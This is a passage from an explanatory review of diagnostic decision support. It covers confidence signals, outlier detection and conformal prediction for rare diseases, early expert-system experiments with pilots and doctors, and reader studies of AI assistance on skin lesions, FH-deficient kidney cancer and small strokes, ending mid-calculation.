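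A clinic also can't select a tenth of its ultra-rare cases, because it doesn't yet know which cases are ultra-rare. When the researchers applied one margin threshold to all 2,000 patients, 200 of the retriever's answers passed, and 58 of those were wrong. Fifteen of the 58 would still have led doctors to a suitable genetic test. But in seven of those 15, the suggested disease is inherited differently from the real one, so the family would have received the wrong advice about which relatives were at risk.

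The margin depends heavily on a full record. When the researchers deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, accuracy in the top tenth of ultra-rare cases fell from 82.8% to 62.4%, and deleting half reduced it to 39.8%. The retriever endorsed no answers for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although it was nearly as accurate for them (19.4%) as for patients with eight to eleven findings (24.0%). Patients on a first visit have short records, so they would seldom get an endorsed answer.

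### Whether any listed answer is right

Jiang and colleagues could not use the patient records to test how well either signal detects a missing disease, because the right diagnosis was always on the list. They instead used a search task with 300 scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts. They hid a random quarter of the abstracts, which left about 24% of the claims with no relevant abstract.

Among claims that still had a relevant abstract, the margin was better than the top score at predicting whether the top abstract was relevant, with an AUC of 0.833 against 0.753. The top score was better at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained, with an AUC of 0.717 against 0.680 for the margin.

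The researchers also matched disease names in medical text to a standard vocabulary, using a method that adds up points for shared words. They had predicted that the top score would be better than the margin at detecting names that had no entry in the vocabulary. It was worse in two of three tests because it mainly reflected which words the name contained. Subtracting an estimate of that effect gave the best results.

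Jiang and colleagues prove that a hospital cannot use its system's scores to choose between the signals unless it also knows which answers were right. Two hospitals could have exactly the same pattern of scores, with the leading answer right for half the patients at each. The right answers could be those with large margins at the first hospital and those with high top scores, whatever the margin, at the second. A system that endorses the half with the largest margins would then be right every time at the first hospital and half the time at the second.

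The problem occurs in practice with LIRICAL, a rare-disease program that reports the same ranking both as likelihood ratios and as probabilities. The margin's AUC was 0.056 higher than the top score's with the ratios but 0.281 lower with the probabilities. Most of the leading probabilities were so close to 100% that they barely differed.

### Flagging patients who are unlike the training data

The scores above all come from the model that may be wrong. Outlier detection instead measures how far a patient lies from the patients in the training data. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for the way measurements vary together. For two measurements that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ,

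distance² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.8. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measurements has a distance of about 1.6. If the patient is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average on one of them, the distance is about 4.7, because the combination is very unusual even though each value is ordinary.

A system will not necessarily get an unusual patient wrong. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' system did best on limb X-rays that showed metal hardware, even though these were uncommon. But a rare illness that resembles a common one is close to the training data, so the system does not flag it. For example, it would not flag a drug reaction that looks like ordinary pneumonia unless the data included the prescription.

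Two tests used hospital records to look for unusual treatment instead of unusual patients. In *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2026) used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients to find decisions that differed from how doctors had treated earlier patients. A panel of experts judged the alerts, and the results suggest that the false-alert rate can be reasonably low and that more extreme differences more often deserve an alert.

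*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes a related system that examines each treatment separately, so it may warn that a drug is missing when the doctor has prescribed a suitable alternative. The experts could review only a limited number of past cases, away from the ward, so the study could not measure interruptions or fatigue from repeated alerts. Both papers appeared online in 2026 but seem to describe older work.

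### Lists of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe the standard procedure. Developers set aside N solved cases that the model did not train on, known as the calibration set. For each case they compute an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. They sort these scores from low to high and choose as the threshold the one in position

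(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable error rate. The list for a new patient contains every diagnosis whose error score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 solved cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest error score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the error score for their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, which would put the diagnosis on the list. This holds for any model, although a poor one will produce long lists.

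The inclusion rate is the share of lists that contain the right diagnosis. (Papers on conformal prediction call this coverage, which here does not mean the share of cases that a system answers.) The guarantee applies to the average inclusion rate over all patients, so, like average accuracy, it can hide failures in a small group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an invented example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. With inclusion rates of 92% and 62% respectively, the average is 90.5%, which meets a 90% guarantee. If a group made up 1% of patients, its lists could omit the right diagnosis every time and the guarantee would still be met, as long as the inclusion rate for everyone else was 91%.

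Large gaps also occur in real data. Ding and colleagues aimed for a 90% inclusion rate on a collection of everyday photographs and achieved 89.8% overall, but the rate was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. Mehrtens and colleagues tested photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. The overall guarantee held, but the inclusion rate was above target for common moles and below it for the other six kinds, including melanoma.

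The shortfall can be small. In *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024), the worst of three methods had an inclusion rate of about 93% for images with signs of disease, against a target of 95%.

No method can guarantee that its lists of possible answers will include the right one at the intended rate for every kind of case, so Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, offer a way to check for uneven results. They train a second model to predict which lists will omit the right answer. If it predicts better than a constant failure rate would, the failures must be concentrated in particular kinds of case. But the second model learns from examples, so it could easily overlook a kind of case with only a handful of them.

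### What a guarantee for each group costs

Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each disease from that disease's solved cases. This guarantees the inclusion rate for every disease, but it needs at least 1/α − 1 cases of each, or nine for a 90% guarantee. With fewer than nine, no threshold is high enough, so the procedure puts the disease on every patient's list. A system that covered 3,000 diseases with eight cases of each would meet the guarantee only by listing all 3,000 for every patient, which would make the list useless.

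Nine cases of a disease that affects 1 patient in 10,000 take about 90,000 patients to collect, and even then the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that it averages over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. A hospital has only one, and an unlucky set can give a poor inclusion rate for as long as the hospital uses it. According to Ding and colleagues, with ten cases of a disease there is an 11% chance that the true inclusion rate is below 80%. With n cases, the standard deviation of the rate is roughly

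√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

Reducing it to two percentage points takes about 220 cases, or 2.2 million patients at the same prevalence.

Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by sharing data between diseases. Ding and colleagues group classes whose error scores follow a similar pattern and calculate one threshold per group. On four image collections, this usually brought each class's inclusion rate closer to the target than the standard methods did, without making the lists too long. But classes with too few cases to place in a group get a threshold based on all the data, so the rarest classes do not benefit from the grouping. Thresholds for rare classes also remain very unreliable under such methods, according to *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025).

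*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) addresses classes with no calibration cases. The method relates the thresholds of classes that have cases to known descriptions of those classes, then uses this relationship to predict thresholds for the others. The guarantee for the overall average still holds, but the thresholds for classes without cases are only predictions, and their quality depends on how closely those classes resemble the rest.

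Jiang and colleagues calculated that a hospital would need about 2,660 endorsed cases to be 90% confident that no more than a fifth of the retriever's endorsed answers are wrong. At 10% coverage, that means about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Allowing 30% to be wrong would require only about 50 endorsed cases. The difference is presumably so large because the retriever's actual error rate was close to a fifth.

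Even those numbers depend on the assumption that cases are independent, but diagnoses of patients with the same disease tend to be right or wrong together. Any hospital will also eventually see diseases that were absent from the calibration data, and when the researchers tested the guarantee on such diseases, it failed in 11% to 44% of trials.

The guarantee also fails when the mix of patients changes. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with images of lymph nodes, both when they changed the proportion that contained cancer and when they used images from other hospitals. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the other hospitals restored the guarantee. A referral centre that sees many unusual diseases would similarly need to recalibrate a system from a general hospital.

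Lists are least informative when there are only two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a system could meet a 90% guarantee by listing both answers for 90% of patients and giving a single wrong answer for the other 10%. Every definite answer would then be wrong. This case is extreme, but it shows why a list with one diagnosis may not be reliable. To select reliable answers, they recommend methods that set a confidence threshold and directly control accuracy among the selected cases.

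### A packet of advice for one patient

*An N-of-1 Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem for Precision Medicine* (Fard, Azhir and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *The Average Patient Fallacy*, proposes a way to combine these signals. ("N-of-1" refers to a study with a single patient.) The proposed system uses specialised AI agents, for example for cardiology, cancer and the care of older people. Each agent estimates the patient's risk and reports how uncertain the estimate is, along with its reasons and sources. A coordinating program combines the estimates into a packet for the doctor, which contains a risk estimate with a range, a flag if the patient is unlike those in the training data, links to the evidence, and the main disagreements between agents.

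The coordinating program gives an agent more weight if its models were trained on many similar patients, if it agrees with the other agents, and if it has been accurate and well calibrated on similar cases. If the patient is too unusual or the agents disagree too much, the program can abstain and pass the case to the doctor with an explanation of the uncertainty.

These rules could work against the patients they are meant to help. When a disease is rare, the one agent that recognises it will disagree with the others and have few similar cases on its record, so the rules will give it little weight. Fard and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a specialist agent take priority when a particularly informative test result is available. They also suggest calculating the risk range by conformal prediction, but a range that is reliable on average may be too narrow for the patients who trigger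 the outlier flag.

The researchers tested the design on simulated patients, and they propose studies of past records and prospective studies as further steps. The patients belonged to three common groups and one rare one. Every patient had two measurements, and those in the rare group had a third that strongly influenced their outcome, so its presence was enough to identify them. Real patients with rare diseases seldom arrive with the decisive test already done. In the scurvy case, there was no vitamin C result until the system identified scurvy as a possibility and ordered the test.

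## Controlled experiments with early expert systems

A flag that marks a patient as unusual, like the one in Fard and colleagues' proposed packet, helps only if the doctor responds to it sensibly. In the 1990s, researchers were already studying how professionals respond to fallible advice. Most of the programs they used were expert systems or similar tools, which rely on rules, disease profiles or calculations that people wrote by hand. Much of that technology is out of date, but the experiments are still useful evidence of how people reason when given advice and how a tool's design affects them.

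### A poor route on the screen

The usual safeguard against brittleness is to leave the final decision to a person. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) and *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) report tests of that safeguard in airline flight planning. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues) describes the experiment with pilots in detail.

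Thirty airline pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four cases, in which storms threatened a flight already in the air, and decided what the plane should do. Ten pilots used each version of the planning tool:

- With the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a weather map, and the program worked out fuel, arrival times and the best altitudes.
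- The request version also let pilots set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these functions and displayed a recommended route as soon as the case began.

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The automatic version recommended an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not allow for the chance that the storms would grow and join. A route to the west was more sensible. The researchers picked this case because the recommendation was poor, but they took the weather from real data.

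| Pilots out of ten who ... | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **explored routes on both sides of the storm (case 1)** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **chose the slower southern route (case 2)** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **explored more than one general direction (case 3)** | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| **chose the risky eastern route (case 3)** | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Smith and colleagues emphasise that four times as many pilots accepted the poor route with the automatic version as with the sketching version, but they report no significance test for this. If the versions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time. An experiment would need about 32 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true acceptance rates of 10% and 40%.

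Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version looked at alternatives to the eastern route, so they were not simply accepting whatever the computer offered. Several worked out a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without examining it in the same way. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

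The first case suggests why they didn't examine it. Pilots with the sketching version had to click on each point along their route, which made them look closely at where the most direct path came near the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a wider detour in case the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who had a computer-generated route checked it on a map of the whole country, where the problem was much less obvious, and decided it looked fine.

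Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, the routes north and south of a storm were almost equally long, but the southern one had headwinds. Four pilots with the sketching version chose the southern route, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display. In the third case, one pilot in the group went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The one pilot who sketched the risky eastern route himself chose each point separately and never compared the two directions as a whole.

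The automatic version could therefore improve average performance but worsen it in the most dangerous case. If 1 flight in 100 were like the third case and the rest were like the second, then based on the pilots' figures, automatic recommendations would prevent about 132 slow routes for every extra risky one. An airline that measured only average fuel and time would see an improvement, even if one flight between two thunderstorms matters more than 132 delays of eight minutes.

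Smith, McCoy and Layton's 1997 paper covers 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. It concludes that a recommendation shown early can affect how people assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives.

A modern planning program could avoid this one's particular mistake by taking the uncertainty of a forecast into account. But *Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder on a military planning tool, points out that every such program simplifies the world and will sometimes give poor advice. Users can still reject an alternative for one fault and fall back on the route already on the screen, however the program calculated that route.

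Smith and colleagues suggest that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them. The program could already find the western route in the third case if a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, so it would only have needed to run its search twice. They also propose a warning when a route passes too close to developing weather. However, they caution that pilots might consider only the displayed routes and miss a better one.

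### Comments on the person's own solution

DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems as programs that take in a problem and the user's partial or final solution and return a critique. They can work with limited knowledge, so they suit problems that no program fully covers. For example, a program can warn that a route passes close to a storm without knowing which route is best.

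In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested critiquing with medical technologists. Before a blood transfusion, laboratory staff check the patient's blood for antibodies that could attack the donated red cells. They identify these antibodies from a pattern of test reactions. One group solved four cases with critiques from AIDA, and another group had no decision support. The group with critiques misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases.

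This comparison shows that critiques can be better than no help, but not that they are better than recommendations. The error rate also combines four cases, so it can't show what happens when a case goes beyond the system's knowledge, which is what a test of brittleness needs to measure.

In principle, critiquing should limit the harm in such cases. A critiquing program for pilots that treated forecasts as certain, like the flight planner, would not warn against the eastern route, but it would not suggest it either. Pilots would choose that route about as often as they do when sketching alone, unless they took the lack of a warning as approval. An incorrect critique can also lead someone to abandon a good plan, so such a program still needs testing on cases where its knowledge is incomplete.

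### Diagnostic lists of varying quality

Diagnostic programs usually offer a list of possibilities instead of one plan. *Effects of a Decision Support System on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 1999) is a study of one of the best known, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which covered more than 650 disorders in internal medicine. The 108 participants, mostly internists and family physicians, entered the findings from written cases and received a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers used three sets of eight cases, sorted by difficulty and by how good QMR's information was likely to be.

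The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could provide better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, and they could use a helpful suggestion even when QMR also listed irrelevant ones. Berner and colleagues think the list reminded physicians of diagnoses they might otherwise have overlooked.

Every physician used QMR, so the study cannot show how much it helped. If physicians had diagnosed 70% of the cases correctly where QMR's information was good and 40% where it was poor, QMR might have raised the first figure from 50% or lowered the second from 60%. It might also have had no effect, with the difference arising because the first set of cases was easier in some other way. Sorting the cases by difficulty makes this last explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. For hard cases in particular, the study doesn't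 show whether the list helped, did harm or made no difference.

*Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* (Segal, Athreya and colleagues, 2016) compared clinicians' diagnoses before and after they used a decision support program. Paediatric rheumatologists, who treat children's joint and immune diseases, are in short supply, so other doctors often see these patients first. The researchers gave 26 clinicians written descriptions of eight real patients. The clinicians could consult books, papers and the internet before listing the likely diagnoses. They then entered the findings into the program, SimulConsult, which covered 5,405 diseases, and revised their lists.

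SimulConsult compares a patient's findings with a stored profile of each disease, which includes the ages at which each finding usually appears and disappears. It can therefore use as evidence the absence of an expected finding or the order in which symptoms developed. It also suggests which further findings would best distinguish between the remaining diagnoses.

An attempt counted as an error if the clinician's list contained neither the correct diagnosis nor its general category. The error rate fell from 28% to 15%. The table groups the same 208 attempts first by case and then by type of clinician.

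| | Errors before using the tool | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| **Two hardest cases** | 34 of 52 (65%) | 17 of 52 (33%) |
| **Other six cases** | 24 of 156 (15%) | 15 of 156 (10%) |
| **Paediatric rheumatologists** | 9 of 80 (11%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| **Emergency physicians** | 26 of 72 (36%) | 10 of 72 (14%) |
| **General paediatricians** | 23 of 56 (41%) | 18 of 56 (32%) |

Two of the eight cases accounted for most of the improvement. They were hard for the clinicians but evidently much easier for the program. The average list shrank from 4.6 diagnoses to 3.5 in the attempts that ended without an error, so longer lists don't explain the gain.

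General paediatricians made the most errors to begin with but improved less than the emergency physicians. Two senior paediatricians made 10 of the 25 errors that the tool failed to correct. With the tool, non-rheumatologists as a group still made errors in 22% of their attempts, twice the rate of rheumatologists without it.

These results probably overstate what the program contributed. Everyone saw each case first without it and then with it, and spent an average of 11 more minutes on the second attempt. Some would have corrected their errors just by thinking again. The first author works for the company that makes the program, and the senior rheumatologist who wrote the case descriptions was also an author. A comparison group that reviewed the cases again without the program would have shown how much of the gain came from reconsidering them.

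In seven attempts, clinicians had the right diagnosis at first and lost it after using the program. They had left out findings, misinterpreted them, entered findings that the description did not support, omitted the age when a symptom began, or rejected a diagnosis the program ranked highly. Some of these problems come from the old technology. A system that reads a written description, as DeepRare can, avoids much of the data entry, but it still can't use a finding no one looked for.

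### Early and late suggestions in general practice

A doctor who uses QMR or SimulConsult has to notice that help is needed, collect the findings and enter them. By then the doctor may already have a diagnosis in mind. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of starting a consultation. Those hypotheses affect which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. A doctor who expects a chest infection may never ask the question that would point to tuberculosis, so the program never receives the answer.

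To test whether earlier suggestions would help, the researchers randomly assigned 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs first read background information and the reason for the visit, then asked for more information, which a researcher supplied on screen.

The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The researchers had produced the lists with DXplain, the Massachusetts General Hospital program, using only the patient's background and main complaint. Two GPs on the research team checked that the lists suited British general practice. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses, in random order, and always included the correct one. Each list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and the GP had to confirm having read it.

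The late group first entered a diagnosis and a plan for managing the patient. They then saw a list of the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answers. The control group received no suggestions.

GPs in the control group diagnosed 63% of cases correctly, compared with 69% in the early group and 65% in the late group. Early suggestions led to about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients and multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.31 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). Late suggestions had no statistically significant effect, with an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37). GPs in the early group didn't noticeably ask more questions or take longer.

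Many evaluations of diagnostic programs use only difficult cases. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a study of the ISABEL program, questions that focus because doctors may miss diagnoses mainly by assessing routine patients incompletely. Kostopoulou and colleagues included easy, moderate and hard cases and found that the effect of early suggestions did not differ significantly between them.

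That doesn't prove that the suggestions help equally at every level of difficulty. The researchers sized the trial to detect an overall effect, and splitting the cases into three levels of difficulty leaves much less data for each comparison. They also report an odds ratio of 1.91 after adding difficulty, experience and their interactions to the analysis. In such a model, this figure normally describes the effect in a reference group, probably the easy cases here, rather than the average effect. If so, the benefit on hard cases could have been smaller.

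In all nine cases, even the easy ones, some of the symptoms fit a more common condition than the correct one, such as irritable bowel syndrome instead of ovarian cancer. The trial therefore tested the situation in which a reminder is most valuable. In ordinary practice the common explanation is usually right, but the trial included no patients for whom it was. Like the tests on journal puzzles, it could not measure the harm from false alarms.

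Early suggestions are practical because a program can produce them from the record and the reason for the visit, and display them without waiting for a doctor to ask. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) built a prototype into a commercial record system for consultations with actors playing patients.

### Why early advice misled pilots and helped doctors

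Early advice made GPs more accurate, but it seemed to make pilots more likely to choose a dangerous route, though that difference was small and may not be real. The simplest explanation is that the GPs got better advice. The lists they were shown always included the right diagnosis, whereas the recommendation pilots were shown in the third case was wrong.

The flight experiment supports this explanation because it included both good and bad recommendations. In the second case, the automatic version recommended the faster northern route, and all ten pilots took it. In the third case, the same version recommended a poor route, and four of the same pilots took it. The recommendation was on the screen from the start in both cases, so timing can't explain the difference. The cases also differed in other ways, though, and the third was harder. Berner and colleagues' results are also consistent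 with this explanation, since physicians did better where QMR's information was better.

The form of the advice may matter too. A flight plan is complete, so a pilot who finds fault with the alternatives can accept it as it is. A GP given 17 diagnoses in random order has no single recommendation to accept and still has to ask questions to choose between them. A list might therefore do less harm than a single recommendation when the advice is poor. The GP trial cannot confirm this because every list included the right diagnosis. If a list left it out, a doctor who had read 17 plausible diagnoses might be even less likely to think of another.

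The GP trial is also weaker evidence against late advice than it seems. Early suggestions had a significant effect and late ones did not, but this does not show that the two differed significantly. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts early suggestions ahead by about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Advice has helped in other experiments where clinicians wrote down their diagnoses before using a program. Segal and colleagues used this order, as did Friedman and colleagues (1999), who tested two diagnostic programs on difficult cases. In the Friedman study, according to Kostopoulou and colleagues, the share of 144 internists' lists that included the right diagnosis rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. The effect was larger for medical students. As in the rheumatology study, some of the gain could have come from a second look at the case.

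The effects of late advice may vary with how firmly people have already committed themselves. GPs in the late group had chosen one diagnosis and decided how to treat the patient. In the rheumatology study, participants listed several diagnoses, which is easier to revise than a single one, and then had to go through the case again with the program. AIDA critiqued the technologists' own work, and a specific objection may be harder to dismiss than a general list of alternatives.

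The flight experiment provides little evidence about the effects of late advice, because pilots with the sketching version never saw the program's route. Hayes and colleagues interpret the research as suggesting that poor advice does less harm when people explore the problem themselves first. That is plausible, but testing it would require a group of pilots who sketched their own routes and then received the bad recommendation.

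To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the timing, form and quality of the advice independently. Neither the flight experiment nor the GP trial included wrong advice given late, which is the condition most relevant to brittleness. More recent experiments on reliance vary some of these features directly.

For rare diseases, an early list seems most promising when the decisive fact, such as a prescription, is already in the record. The lists in the GP trial took account of the patient's current medications. But a reaction as rare as the one in the antibiotic case might not appear on a list of 17, and each possibility is likely to get less attention as the list grows.

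## Reader studies of AI assistance on difficult cases

QMR and DXplain gave doctors lists of possible diagnoses. AI systems that read medical images usually give a single answer, sometimes with a probability or a mark on the image. Several reader studies have tested this kind of advice on difficult cases. Clinicians usually read the images with and without the advice some weeks apart, so that they are less likely to remember them.

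In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 clinicians to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the clinicians saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis. The least experienced clinicians gained the most, and those who were sure of their first answer were less likely to change it. But when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong predictions, even experts did worse.

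*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on chest X-rays on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident but fell when it was uncertain. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although the same X-ray may well mislead both.

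In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists to find out which ones benefit from AI assistance. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who benefited, and radiologists who did worse without help did not consistently gain more from it. The AI's errors strongly affected the results.

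### A cancer that few pathologists learned to recognise

Fumarate hydratase-deficient (FH-deficient) renal cell carcinoma makes up less than 0.4% of kidney cancers. It progresses quickly and looks much like other kidney cancers under the microscope. *AI의 희귀 질환 진단* (iNews24, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization first listed it in 2016, so most pathologists did not learn about it in training. Confirming the diagnosis takes further tests, such as genetic tests, which doctors may not order unless they suspect the disease. *Diagnostic Practice and Awareness of SDH and FH Deficient Renal Cell Carcinoma* (UroToday), a report on an Italian survey, reports that access to these tests is uneven outside reference centres.

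Researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul built an AI to flag FH-deficient kidney cancer on tissue slides. Doctors had suspected the disease from the start in only 36% of the 39 patients who had it. Of the 335 slides in the study, 39 showed the cancer, and the researchers used 19 of those for training. The AI divides a slide into small squares and classifies each as FH-deficient cancer, another kidney cancer or normal tissue. It then labels the slide by comparing the number of squares in the two cancer classes. Its AUC was 0.954 on the hospital's own test slides and 0.820 and 0.867 on two external sets. The last two figures are very uncertain because the external sets contained only five and three slides of the cancer.

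The researchers then asked 21 pathologists to judge whether each of 30 slides showed FH-deficient cancer. Half of the slides did. Seven pathologists specialised in urological disease, seven had other specialties and seven were residents. Eleven worked without the AI first and ten with it first, in two sessions two weeks apart. The AI displayed its yes-or-no answer and a coloured map of the slide, but no probability. The pathologists did not know how accurate the AI was.

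Median accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.3%. Median precision, the share of a reader's positive diagnoses that were correct, rose from 66.7% to 77.8%. Sensitivity also rose, from 53.3% to 66.7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The change in the median overstates the typical gain. The 21 pathologists gave 630 answers in each condition and got 404 right without the AI and 452 with it. Average accuracy therefore rose 7.6 points, from 64.1% to 71.7%, while median accuracy rose 13.3 points. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 slides (83.3%), so the pathologists would have done better on average by copying all its answers.

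| | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **25 slides that the AI got right (525 answers)** | 367 (70%) | 422 (80%) |
| **5 slides that the AI got wrong (105 answers)** | 37 (35%) | 30 (29%) |

The slides that the AI got wrong were also much harder for the pathologists. When a pathologist's unaided answer matched the AI's, it was right 84% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if their errors had been independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists ignored this kind of overlap in errors.

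The researchers asked whether each slide showed FH-deficient cancer, so everyone had reason to suspect it on every slide, with or without the AI. This removed the main obstacle to diagnosing it. A flag might help more in ordinary work, where the pathologist may not have the cancer in mind.

### Receptive and cautious readers

The Asan researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide the pathologists into 14 "receptive" readers and 7 "cautious" ones, apparently based on two rates calculated for each pathologist. For the acceptance rate, they took the slides that the pathologist got wrong without the AI and the AI got right, and calculated the share that the pathologist got right with the AI. The second rate is the share of the AI's five errors on which the pathologist gave the same wrong answer as the AI.

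Receptive readers had a median acceptance rate of 73.2%, against 44.4% for cautious readers. The AI was wrong on five slides, and the median receptive reader matched its answer on four of them, against three for the median cautious reader. Two pathologists had the same acceptance rate, 55.6%, but one matched the AI on three of its errors and the other on four, and they were placed in different groups. If the grouping algorithm used these rates, the groups would be expected to differ on them.

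Readers can also give the same wrong answer as the AI without having followed it. The pathologists gave 75 wrong answers on the five slides with the AI, but for 60 of those answers, the same pathologist had also been wrong without it.

| Five slides that the AI got wrong | Receptive readers | Cautious readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong without AI** | 48 of 70 (69%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| **Wrong with AI** | 57 of 70 (81%) | 18 of 35 (51%) |
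| **Right without AI but wrong with it** | 13 of 22 | 2 of 15 |

Receptive readers were therefore somewhat worse on these slides even without advice. The last row is better evidence that the AI misled them more often, though the numbers are small.

Receptive readers still gained more in this test. Their average accuracy rose by 9.3 points, compared with 4.3 for cautious readers, because the AI was right on five slides out of six. If readers had treated a worse AI's advice the way they treated this one's, the cautious group would have gained more once the AI's accuracy fell below about two-thirds. An AI could easily be that inaccurate on a kind of case that was rare in its training data.

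The researchers conclude that skill in using AI is separate from diagnostic skill and experience, and that training should suit each person's style. The data are too limited to establish this. The researchers found no significant relation between specialty or seniority and the use of advice, but with seven people in each category they could have missed a large one. The study also doesn't show that the same person would be receptive on another day or with another AI.

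Some of the apparent responses to advice must also be ordinary inconsistency. On 36 occasions, a pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it, even though the AI's answer was correct and so can hardly have misled them. Also, the ten people who used the AI first gave their "initial" unaided answers two weeks after their assisted ones.

When the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it, those who kept the right answer took a median of 43.4 seconds, and those who switched took 27.2. Taking more time may have helped pathologists resist the AI's error, but they may also have taken longer because they saw a reason to disagree. To find out whether slowing readers down helps, researchers would have to change the interface and measure the effect.

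### Small and early strokes on MRI

Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, studied a common disease in its less visible forms. They tested JLK-DWI, a commercial program that marks suspected strokes on diffusion MRI, a scan on which recently damaged brain tissue looks bright. They called a stroke challenging if it met either of two conditions:

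- The damaged area was under 0.5 ml and lay in the region that the arteries at the back of the brain supply.
- The damaged area was under 1 ml and lay in the region that the front arteries supply, and the scan took place within three hours of the first symptoms.

About a quarter of the 3,623 strokes in the hospital's records met this definition. The definition depends on the stroke and the timing of the scan, not on whether anyone missed the stroke.

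Five readers, four residents in radiology or neurology and one neuroradiologist with four years' experience, judged 250 scans. Of these, 130 showed challenging strokes, 40 showed larger strokes, and 80 showed no visible damage and came from patients who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a short episode of stroke-like symptoms. With the AI, sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6% and specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%. All the readers found every larger stroke with or without the AI, so the whole gain in sensitivity came from the challenging strokes, where it rose from 66.8% to about 88%.

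On these scans, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 94.1% but a specificity of 50.0%, so it marked a stroke on half of the scans that had none. The readers dismissed most of these false marks. With the AI's help, they nearly matched its sensitivity and kept most of the specificity they had without it. This is much closer to complementarity than the kidney cancer result.

The false marks that misled readers were the plausible ones. About 40% of the AI's false marks came from distortions where different tissues meet, such as the border between brain and skull, and readers rarely accepted those. Of the 19 marks that turned a correct negative answer into a false alarm, 11 were in the internal capsule or the pons, deep parts of the brain where small strokes often occur.

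### The exchange where strokes are uncommon

Whether higher sensitivity justifies lower specificity depends on how many of the people scanned have had a stroke. In the test, 68% had. If s is the share of scans that show a stroke, then for every 1,000 scans

extra strokes found = 160 × s

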